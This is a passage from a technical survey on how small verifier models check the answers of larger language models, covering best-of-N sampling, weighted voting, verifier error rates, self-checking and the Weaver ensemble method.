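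Whether it is better to pick the top-scoring answer or any accepted answer depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar compared the two methods on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using a combined score from many verifiers for the first and accept-or-reject verdicts from eight AI judges for the second. On MATH-500, choosing the top score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, and the judges' verdicts gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing the top score gave about 43%, while a single judge's verdicts gave 46% to 49%.

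### Why weighted voting can do better

Verifier-weighted voting counts each sample's vote in proportion to its score. The result depends partly on how often each wrong answer occurs, which the ROC curve does not show.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a plain majority vote over enough samples always returns the generator's most common answer. If the generator gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 25% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many others, the vote returns that wrong answer.

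The example verifier's verdicts can also decide which samples vote. The right answer appears in 10% of samples, and the verifier accepts 90% of those, so accepted samples with the right answer make up 9% of the total. If the verifier accepts 30% of the solutions that reach the most popular wrong answer, that answer's share falls to 7.5%. With enough samples, this weighted vote is right every time, whereas rejection sampling with the same verifier is right 25% of the time. The vote only requires the right answer to have more accepted samples than any single wrong answer, while the accuracy of rejection sampling depends on the combined share of all the wrong answers.

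If the popular wrong answer instead made up 35% of samples, it would keep 10.5% and win every time. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can keep falling short of the best answer however many samples it uses, even if every score is exactly right. For example, when answers can be partly right, one that deserves half the score of a fully right answer beats it if it is more than twice as common.

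### When more samples make best-of-N worse

Accuracy can also fall as N grows. Cobbe and colleagues found that it fell beyond about 400 samples. Suppose a particular wrong answer turns up about once in every 1,000 samples, and the verifier gives it the highest possible score. Best-of-N returns this answer whenever it appears, which happens about 1% of the time with 10 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. Because this answer is so rare, the verifier could still be almost perfect on average.

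Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the best achievable quality by at most about:

C/N + √(N × ε²)

Here ε² is the verifier's average squared error on the generator's answers, and C measures how rarely the generator produces good ones. If answers are either right or wrong, C is 1/p. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The best N balances these two effects and is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so dividing ε by 10 multiplies the best N by only about 4.6.

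Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can get worse at this rate in the worst case, but not that it does so with every verifier. When answers are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that it can get worse only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave, which happens when some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right than lower-scoring ones. The overrated answer above creates such a curve because the strictest thresholds accept only that answer.

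Wrong answers can also win at large N simply because their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse scores that follow bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

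N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This number is very sensitive to the spread. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for right answers is 1, the number is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 when it is 1.25.

Yano and colleagues propose stopping at an estimate of this number. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average represents the right answers. It therefore needs no labels, but it could mislead if the verifier consistently prefers wrong answers.

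Huang and colleagues instead replace best-of-N with a method that chooses an answer at random, favouring high scores but capping how much it can raise any answer's probability. With a 20-fold cap, for example, the method would choose the one-in-1,000 answer at most 2% of the time, however large N became. On GSM8K, with an open reward model as the verifier, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

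### Averages and shared mistakes

The formulas for coverage and precision are exact for a single problem if the generator writes each answer separately and the TPR and FPR are for that problem. Most papers report averages over many problems, and using those averages in the formulas can give badly wrong results.

For example, Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, its coverage with 10 samples would be 96%. Its measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

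An average FPR can also understate how useful a verifier is. Suppose that the verifier with a 30% FPR accepts every wrong answer on 30% of problems and none on the rest. With a p of 0.1 and enough samples, rejection sampling is right about 9% of the time on those 30% of problems and always right on the others. Overall accuracy is 73%, compared with 25% for a verifier with the same average error rates whose mistakes are spread evenly across problems.

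Adding a second verifier helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Requiring two independent verifiers like the one in the example to both accept an answer would multiply the odds that it is correct by 9 instead of 3, raising precision on the harder problem from 25% to 50%. But real verifiers often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of using one changed the system's accuracy there by at most 0.3 points.

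On GPQA, nine verdicts did help by 4.8 points with 64 samples. A calculation from the judges' average error rates had overestimated the gain at 10.0 points because it ignored how those rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Using error rates for each question, estimated from a small set of labelled answers, lowered the prediction to 4.6 points.

### Checking parts of an answer

Sometimes a verifier cannot judge a whole answer reliably but can check a claim within it. For example, several answers to a question about a medical scan might disagree about which organ it shows. A single check of the organ counts in favour of every answer that names it correctly and against the others. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for selecting, within a limited budget, the checks most likely to change which answer is chosen.

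In principle, checking individual claims can require far fewer checks than checking whole answers. If 64 answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks, one per claim, are enough to find the right answer. Checking whole answers one at a time takes 60 checks for a success rate above 95%. However, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the improvement must be small if the checks add little information to the vote.

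This limit seems to have mattered in the experiments, which used 16 answers to each question in four sets of medical image questions. The method scored only 0.26 to 0.58 points higher than a majority vote, and on two of the four sets the difference was within the margin of error. The judge model's verdicts on single claims were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, though its verdicts on whole answers were more informative. The judge had 235 billion parameters and the generator 30 billion, so a small verifier might do even worse on these checks.

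Many of the remaining errors were ones that no verifier could have fixed by choosing a different answer. On one of the four sets, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions, and for 706 of those, none of the 16 sampled answers was right.

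## How a verifier's error rates change with the generator and the problem

The calculations in the previous section used the same TPR and FPR for every generator and problem, but real verifiers' rates vary with both. A verifier that catches most of a weak generator's mistakes may miss most of a strong generator's, and one that accepts correct answers to easy problems may reject correct answers to hard ones. This variation matters especially for a small verifier, because the generator it checks is usually more capable than it is.

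### Is checking easier than solving?

The usual argument for small verifiers is that checking an answer takes less ability than finding one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this is true when a question has exactly one right answer. Anyone who can solve such a question can also check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own, while someone who can only check might have to try a huge number of candidates to find the answer. But when a question has many right answers, solving can be easier than checking. For example, drawing two networks with different structures is simple, since you can give them different numbers of connections, but telling whether two given networks have the same structure can be much harder.

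A task that is easier in theory may still be too hard for a particular model. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the "generation-verification gap", the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers a verifier favours. When the verifier simply accepts or rejects answers, this gap equals the verifier gain. They used base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length, and mostly had them check their own answers.

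On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 8.8%, and checking its own answers raised this by 17.0 percentage points. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained nothing, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen plenty of maths being checked during training but little Sudoku.

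If so, training could supply the missing skill. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while barely improving at producing right ones. The paper also tests this with a 1-billion-parameter model on checking whether a route visits every point in a network once and returns to the start.

Checking has less of an advantage over answering when the question is factual, since someone who doesn't know a country's capital can't easily check a claim about it either. On a set of trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the conclusion that facts have no gap. In its experiments with invented facts, models did check better than they answered, but only after enough exposure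 to the facts in training. Models may have seen the facts in trivia questions so often that the gap has closed. Both results concern checking from memory.

### Why verifiers reject correct answers

Zhou and colleagues tested how verifiers' error rates vary across models and problems. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a generator and a verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The models were general-purpose, with no special training in verification. As a verifier, each model read a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

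A problem's difficulty was measured by how often the 15 models solved it, with 64 attempts each. In all three subjects, the true positive rate (TPR) rose steadily as problems became easier, while the false positive rate (FPR) showed no consistent trend.

The verifiers' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, without being told to. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls share a colour, and returning either one works, so the answer is 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter generator got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

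On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its false rejections, according to a second model that read its reasoning. Such mistakes are common, but they don't explain most of the false rejections.

A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, and if the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of those. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on their hardest text-reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

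A small verifier that works this way is likely to reject correct answers to problems that the generator gets right but the verifier would get wrong, which are the problems where a larger generator is most useful. Drawing more samples can make up for a TPR of 50%, but it won't help if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem.

### Why stronger generators' mistakes are harder to catch

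The FPR depends much more on which model wrote the answer. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, Zhou and colleagues found that the FPR on maths problems was 32% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for answers from Qwen3-32B. A verifier can therefore miss most of a generator's mistakes even when it has more than twice as many parameters.

The weaker generators more often made mistakes that anyone could spot without solving the problem, such as bad arithmetic, a contradiction or a missing final answer. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to find the chance that two primes, each chosen at random from the first six, add up to an even number. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave the chance as 100%. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction for the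 verifier to detect.

Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems where each had given at least one wrong answer, so the result is not simply due to strong generators failing on harder problems. Faulty answer keys could still explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, a verifier that rightly accepts a strong generator's correct answer is marked as mistaken. The same trend also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, with verifiers that reasoned at length, and under two other sets of instructions, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first.

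We can estimate the effect on accuracy with the precision formula from the previous section. The FPRs below are the measured ones, while the generators' accuracies and the TPRs are assumptions:

- A generator that is right 60% of the time, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 32%, gives a precision of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.128), or about 81%.
- A generator that is right 90% of the time, with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 83%, gives a precision of 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.083), or about 91%.

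The verifier gain falls from 21 points to about 1, mostly because the stronger generator has less room to improve. Even if the FPR had stayed at 32%, the gain would have been only 6.5 points. The higher FPR removes most of that gain. To raise the stronger generator's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the verifier would have to reject just over half of the generator's wrong answers instead of 17%.

Verification tends to narrow the gap between generators. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B. With GPT-4o as the verifier for both, the gap was 2.5 points. This supports pairing a small generator with a strong verifier, whereas small verifiers are meant to be paired with large generators.

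Song and colleagues tested small verifiers on answers from larger generators, using Qwen2 base models and 128 answers to each GSM8K question. The verifier scored each answer either by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" or by writing out some reasoning and then a mark from 1 to 10. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from keeping only the higher-scoring answers.

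| Verifier | 7-billion generator, probability | 7-billion generator, written mark | 72-billion generator, probability | 72-billion generator, written mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +4.9 | −1.4 | −4.1 | −3.1 |
| 1.5 billion | +5.3 | +1.6 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 7 billion | +4.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 72 billion | +11.5 | +5.3 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

A verifier with half a billion parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy by 4.9 points with one method and lowered it by 1.4 points with the other. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter generator's accuracy with both methods. Where accuracy fell, the answers the verifier scored highest were wrong more often than the rest. The 7-billion-parameter verifier raised the largest generator's accuracy by only one point.

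Despite these small gains, strong generators can still benefit from a better verifier. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a perfect verifier by using the answer key to pick the best of five answers. This improved the results of all nine models tested, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, on tasks that ranged from competition maths to planning a meeting. The improvement came from recognising correct answers that were already among the samples.

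### When a small verifier matches GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better judges. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time.

On hard problems, models that were better at solving were little better at judging. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard maths problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues think that neither was good enough at these problems for the difference to matter. Nearly every model could solve the easiest problems, but a model that knows the right answer can still miss the error in a persuasive solution. Qwen2.5-7B solved almost all of these problems, as Qwen3-32B did, but its balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower.

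This pattern helps to explain when a cheap verifier can replace an expensive one. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o, and found that their verifier gains were similar in three situations:

- On very easy problems, both accept nearly all the correct answers, and there are few wrong ones to remove.
- On very hard problems, neither can judge reliably.
- With strong generators, both accept most of the mistakes.

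In all three cases, neither verifier gained more than about 10 points over a single unchecked answer. The larger gains came with weaker generators and problems of intermediate difficulty, where GPT-4o was clearly the better verifier. A claim that a small verifier performs as well as a large one should therefore include the size of the gain, since the two may be equal either because the small one is good or because neither helps.

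Zhou and colleagues suggest labeling a few hundred of the generator's answers and comparing the balanced accuracy of the two verifiers on them. In their experiments, a small difference correctly indicated that the cheaper verifier would do almost as well. The answers need to come from the generator that the verifier will judge, not from another model or a set of invented mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors its generator tends to make.

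### Why it helps to use a different family of models

A verifier that reasons like its generator may accept the same wrong arguments. Lu and colleagues studied this on nine benchmarks, using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Qwen3), and answers from other families. Verifier gain was lowest for self-checking and highest across families.

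They also measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The more similar a generator's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, greater similarity also went with lower gains.

Stronger models gained least from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models already checked their work while solving, so they searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Earlier checking is a plausible reason that a second check helped the stronger models less, although we can't tell from phrase counts whether the earlier checks found any mistakes.

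This may also explain an apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that self-checking became more useful as models were trained with more compute. They expressed the gain as a share of the possible improvement, and their base models were older and did less checking of their own. Lu and colleagues found that training base models further to reason reduced the gain from self-checking and increased the gain from checking answers from other model families.

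Using a verifier from a different family than the generator probably helps less than these averages imply, because the comparison does not hold the generator fixed. When a strong Qwen3 model checks itself, the generator is strong, but many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker generators' mistakes are easier to catch. The results therefore don't show how much replacing a small verifier with an equally capable model from another family would improve verification.

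Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Self-checking can still work if it brings in something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, look up a source that the first attempt never consulted, or follow a checklist that people wrote after seeing earlier failures. Without such help, self-checking can be very unreliable. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

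In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, verifiers added most on Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME problems, and less on questions about science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. This agrees with what Song and colleagues found for trivia. Most of the evidence on small verifiers comes from maths, so it probably overstates how much the same verifiers would help with factual questions.

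### Tests with frontier models

The generators in these studies are now old. Mathematical proofs written by newer models are a harder test, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by an invalid argument, and the verifier has to find the flaw. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled 888 proofs written by leading models, and 11 models then judged each proof.

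The table shows five of the verifiers, with the percentage of undergraduate-level proofs each could write itself. The last column is TPR divided by FPR, the factor by which a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

| Verifier | Proofs solved (%) | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 78.9 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 29.4 | 2.7 |
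| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 1.6 |
| Intern-S2-Preview (35 billion) | 27.0 | 95.2 | 61.3 | 1.6 |

Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, was as informative a judge of proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus wrote more than twice as many valid proofs. Both accepted about three in five invalid proofs, so this is another case of a small verifier matching a large one when both perform poorly. The test was especially hard for Intern-S2-Preview because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which it had given inconsistent verdicts.

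On a subset of 31 problems, models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so they were only slightly better judges overall. In nearly all of its false rejections, GPT-5.5 treated a minor issue, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. It also missed kinds of mistakes that it rarely made itself. Incomplete arguments and similar structural faults caused 2 of its 94 failures when it wrote proofs, but appeared in 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted.

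*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that smaller models had lower balanced accuracy almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. Sometimes a verifier repeated the flawed step and agreed with it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as complete.

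*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In at least 89% of the false acceptances, the judge adopted the stronger model's rule and went through its examples without testing the rule on the new grid. A verifier that solves the problem independently may reject a correct answer because its own is wrong, but one that follows the generator's reasoning may repeat the generator's mistake.

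Better instructions can reduce the problem. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* combined 12 verdicts from the same model, five using a general instruction and one using each of seven specialised instructions, such as looking for misused theorems. The system accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models when they gave a single verdict, but it required 12 times as many calls. The wording also matters for large models. A strict step-by-step instruction lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3 points because it made the model reject too many valid proofs.

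A verifier can reject a wrong solution without finding the mistake. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues, but gave a sound reason for only 55.1%. Scoring only the verdicts can hide a difference between small and large verifiers, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Hard2Verify*. They tested verifiers on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters both judged whole solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 84%. When they had to identify the first wrong step, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger one 64%. The smaller verifier might therefore do as well at choosing among finished answers, but it would be less reliable for telling the generator what to fix.

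There is less evidence outside mathematics. *Blind Spots* (2026) examined tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A 9-billion-parameter generator, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each task, and several models tried to pick out a successful one. In one set of tasks, choosing at random succeeded on 42.0%. Tmax-9B, a verifier the same size as the generator, raised this to 55.4%. That gain is only 31% of what a perfect verifier would have achieved. The paper concludes that small models are substantially worse than frontier models at recognising successful attempts, even when the small models can produce them.

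The kind of verifier can affect whether false acceptances or false rejections are more common. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check solutions instead of judging each solution themselves. In all 36 set-ups, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything, often because they checked for something that the task did not require.

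### What these results mean for trained verifiers

Zhou et al. and Lu et al. studied general-purpose models prompted to act as verifiers. Many small verifiers are instead specialists trained on thousands of labelled answers, so some of the findings should carry over better than others.

The link between solving and judging may be weaker in a model trained only to score solutions, because it never has to produce one. On GSM8K, Song and colleagues' prompted half-billion-parameter model made a 72-billion-parameter generator worse, whereas the trained 350-million-parameter verifier in *TinyGSM* added 10.1 points to a 1.3-billion-parameter generator. The generators differ too much for a fair comparison, but the contrast shows that a small prompted model's failure does not rule out small verifiers in general.

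Training can also change which errors a verifier makes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a trained 7-billion-parameter verifier, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the wrong answers in that test were made by altering correct ones, so the verifier could accept a much larger share of a strong generator's real mistakes.

Training a verifier is unlikely to remove the difficulty of judging strong generators, because part of that difficulty comes from the answers. Pandit and colleagues tested a trained 72-billion-parameter process reward model that had scored 78.3 out of 100 on an earlier benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. It scored 37.3 on the solutions by GPT-5 and the other frontier models. The problems were also harder, so the stronger generators may account for only part of the drop.

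Kong and colleagues got the most encouraging result by training Intern-S2-Preview on about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. On 94 proofs kept out of training, its FPR fell from 48.4% to 23.0% and its TPR rose from 76.1% to 81.4%. When a proof had to pass all eight of eight separate checks to be accepted, the FPR was 15.0% and the TPR 79.4%. GPT-5.5, with a single check, had an FPR of 20.0% and a TPR of 63.2% on the same proofs. The trained model might do less well on a new collection of problems, though, because it had seen other proofs from this one.

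## Kinds of small verifier: scoring answers, steps and internal activations

Some trained verifiers read finished answers, some judge one step at a time, and others read the numbers that the generator computes internally as it writes. A verifier may return a score immediately or write out its reasoning first. These choices affect how many labels the verifier needs for training and how much computation it adds to each answer.

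### Scoring whole answers

Verifiers much smaller than their generators soon followed the 2021 experiment. In 2022, Li, Lin and colleagues described DIVERSE, which used a verifier with about 0.4 billion parameters to score solutions by OpenAI's code-davinci-002. OpenAI never published that model's size, but it was derived from GPT-3 and probably had about 175 billion parameters. DIVERSE reached 83.2% on GSM8K. The previous best published score, 74.4%, came from a majority vote with a different generator, PaLM, so the difference does not measure what the verifier added.

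LEVER (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) paired the same OpenAI model with verifiers of at most a few billion parameters. The generator wrote short programs and database queries, and the verifier read each one along with its output. Accuracy on four benchmarks was 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points higher than with the generator alone. Some of that gain probably came from including the output, since an empty table or a negative price is a sign of a faulty program.

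Both systems needed marked solutions for training. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) describe Weaver, a method for cases where labels are scarce but verifiers are plentiful. They collected 33 open verifiers, some of them reward models trained to score answers and others general-purpose models prompted to judge them. The accuracy of the answers these verifiers picked differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

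Averaging all the scores lets the bad verifiers drag down the good ones. Giving each verifier its own weight worked better, by up to 11.2 points, but learning the weights in the usual way takes many labels. Weaver needs very few:

1. Sample 100 answers to each question and score every answer with every verifier.
2. Convert the scores to accept or reject, and drop the verifiers that look unreliable.
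3. Estimate each remaining verifier's TPR and FPR from how often pairs of verifiers accept the same answers.
4. Combine the verdicts into a probability that each answer is right, and return the answer with the highest.

It may seem impossible to estimate error rates without knowing which answers are right, but the agreement between verifiers contains the necessary information. Two verifiers that can both recognise right answers will tend to accept the same ones, while two that accept answers at random will overlap only by chance. Let p be the share of answers that are right. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, then:

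excess agreement = p × (1 − p) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

Excess agreement is how much more often verifiers A and B both accept an answer than they would if their verdicts were unrelated.

For example, with three verifiers and a p of 0.5, the excess agreement might be 6 percentage points for A and B, 3 points for A and C, and 2 points for B and C. Dividing each by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25, gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Then 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, which is the square of the difference between A's TPR and FPR. If A is better than chance, that difference is 0.6, which makes the difference 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. If A accepts 60% of all answers, its TPR must be 90% and its FPR 30%.

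With 33 verifiers, there are far more equations than unknowns, and Weaver searches for the error rates that best fit the equations. Only overall figures such as p require labels, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated these from 1% of the questions, about 5 to 10.

The combined probability can favor an answer that fewer verifiers accept. If B and C each accept half of all answers, B's TPR and FPR are 70% and 30%, and C's are 60% and 40%. As before, each acceptance multiplies the odds by TPR / FPR, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). Starting from even odds, an answer that passes B and C but fails A has a 33% chance of being right. An answer that passes only A has a 46% chance, so Weaver ranks it higher.

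This calculation can fail because it assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently. If two verifiers accept the same wrong answers, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Iyengar's AI judges often shared mistakes, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

Even so, the method worked well. The table shows the percentage of questions that the generator, Llama 3.3 70B, answered correctly. The two MMLU benchmarks contain exam questions on many subjects.

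| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote of 100 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Average score of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier (coverage) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

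Weaver closed almost four fifths of the gap between majority vote and a perfect verifier. Simple averaging did worse than majority vote, even though it used only reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard.

The ensemble's members have up to 72 billion parameters, and running them all takes over thirty times as much computation as generating the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore used the ensemble to train a small verifier. They trained ModernBERT-Large, a 396-million-parameter model that reads text but does not generate it, to predict the probability that Weaver assigned to each answer.

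The resulting verifier is less than 1% of the generator's size. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and beat majority vote by 23.2 points. It cut the computation used for verification by 99.97%, and total computation, including generating the answers, by about 97%. Checking the answers with it adds 0.57% to the computation needed to generate them.

This is one of the largest gains reported for a verifier so much smaller than its generator, but the test was narrow. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained the small verifier on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the other 20%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the test set contained about 40, each worth 2.5 points. The 23-point lead over majority vote is about nine questions, which is unlikely to be luck. The 98.2% figure is much less precise than it looks, because the small verifier and the full ensemble differ by less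 than one question.

It also seems unlikely that a model with 0.4 billion parameters learned enough science to judge graduate-level questions. It may instead have learned how Llama's right answers to this kind of question tend to differ from its wrong ones. Using the method on a new subject or with a new generator will probably require running the large ensemble again to produce new training data.

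### Scores and written verdicts

A discriminative verifier reads an answer and returns a score, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Generative verification takes much more computing time because a language model can read all the words of a text at once but has to write them one at a time.

Montgomery and colleagues compared the running times of discriminative and generative verifiers on AIME 2025. Their 32-billion-parameter generator took 1,434 seconds to write 32 solutions on one GPU. A discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored all of them in 1.7 seconds. Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, took 3,424 seconds to check all 32 solutions twice.

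Montgomery and colleagues trained the discriminative verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The penalty for each pair was −log σ(r − w), where r is the score of the right solution, w is the score of the wrong one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the penalty is 0.13, and if the scores are swapped, it is 2.13. This trains the verifier to rank right solutions above wrong ones, whereas the 2021 verifier was trained to give each solution a score close to 0 or 1. They left out problems whose ten sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because these provide no such pairs.

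As best-of-32 lost to majority vote on all three maths tests, they combined the scores with the vote. Besides the verifier-weighted vote, they used a rule called pessimistic verification, which averages the scores of the samples that share an answer and then deducts a penalty if there are few of them:

score of an answer = average verifier score − 0.5 × ln(N) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of samples that gave the answer. With 32 samples, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. If scores run from 0 to 1, the more common answer beats a unique answer with a perfect score as long as its own average score is above about 0.24. The rule did slightly better than the weighted vote on three of the four benchmarks and beat majority vote on all four by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

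Montgomery and colleagues then compared this system with one that used Heimdall, giving each the same total time for generating and checking solutions. With 13.8 minutes per problem, the system with the small discriminative verifier scored 15.3 points higher on AIME 2025. Most of this gap arose because the Heimdall system had time to write and check only one or two solutions, while the other could write and score about sixteen. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to check four solutions, the gap was 2.8 points.

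When Heimdall checked each solution twice, it became the better choice once compute reached about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, slightly more than generating 32 solutions requires. At that point, additional solutions rarely change the result, so judging the solutions more accurately helps more than adding to them.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of the verdict's form from the effect of the verifier's size, because Heimdall was more than twenty times larger than the verifier it was compared with. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared both forms using verifiers that were built from the same underlying models and judged solutions step by step.

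Reasoning models that hadn't been trained as verifiers were bad at checking solutions. Small changes to the instructions shifted their scores by 3 to 4 points, and many of their checks never reached a usable verdict. In some checks, the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In others, it tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution.

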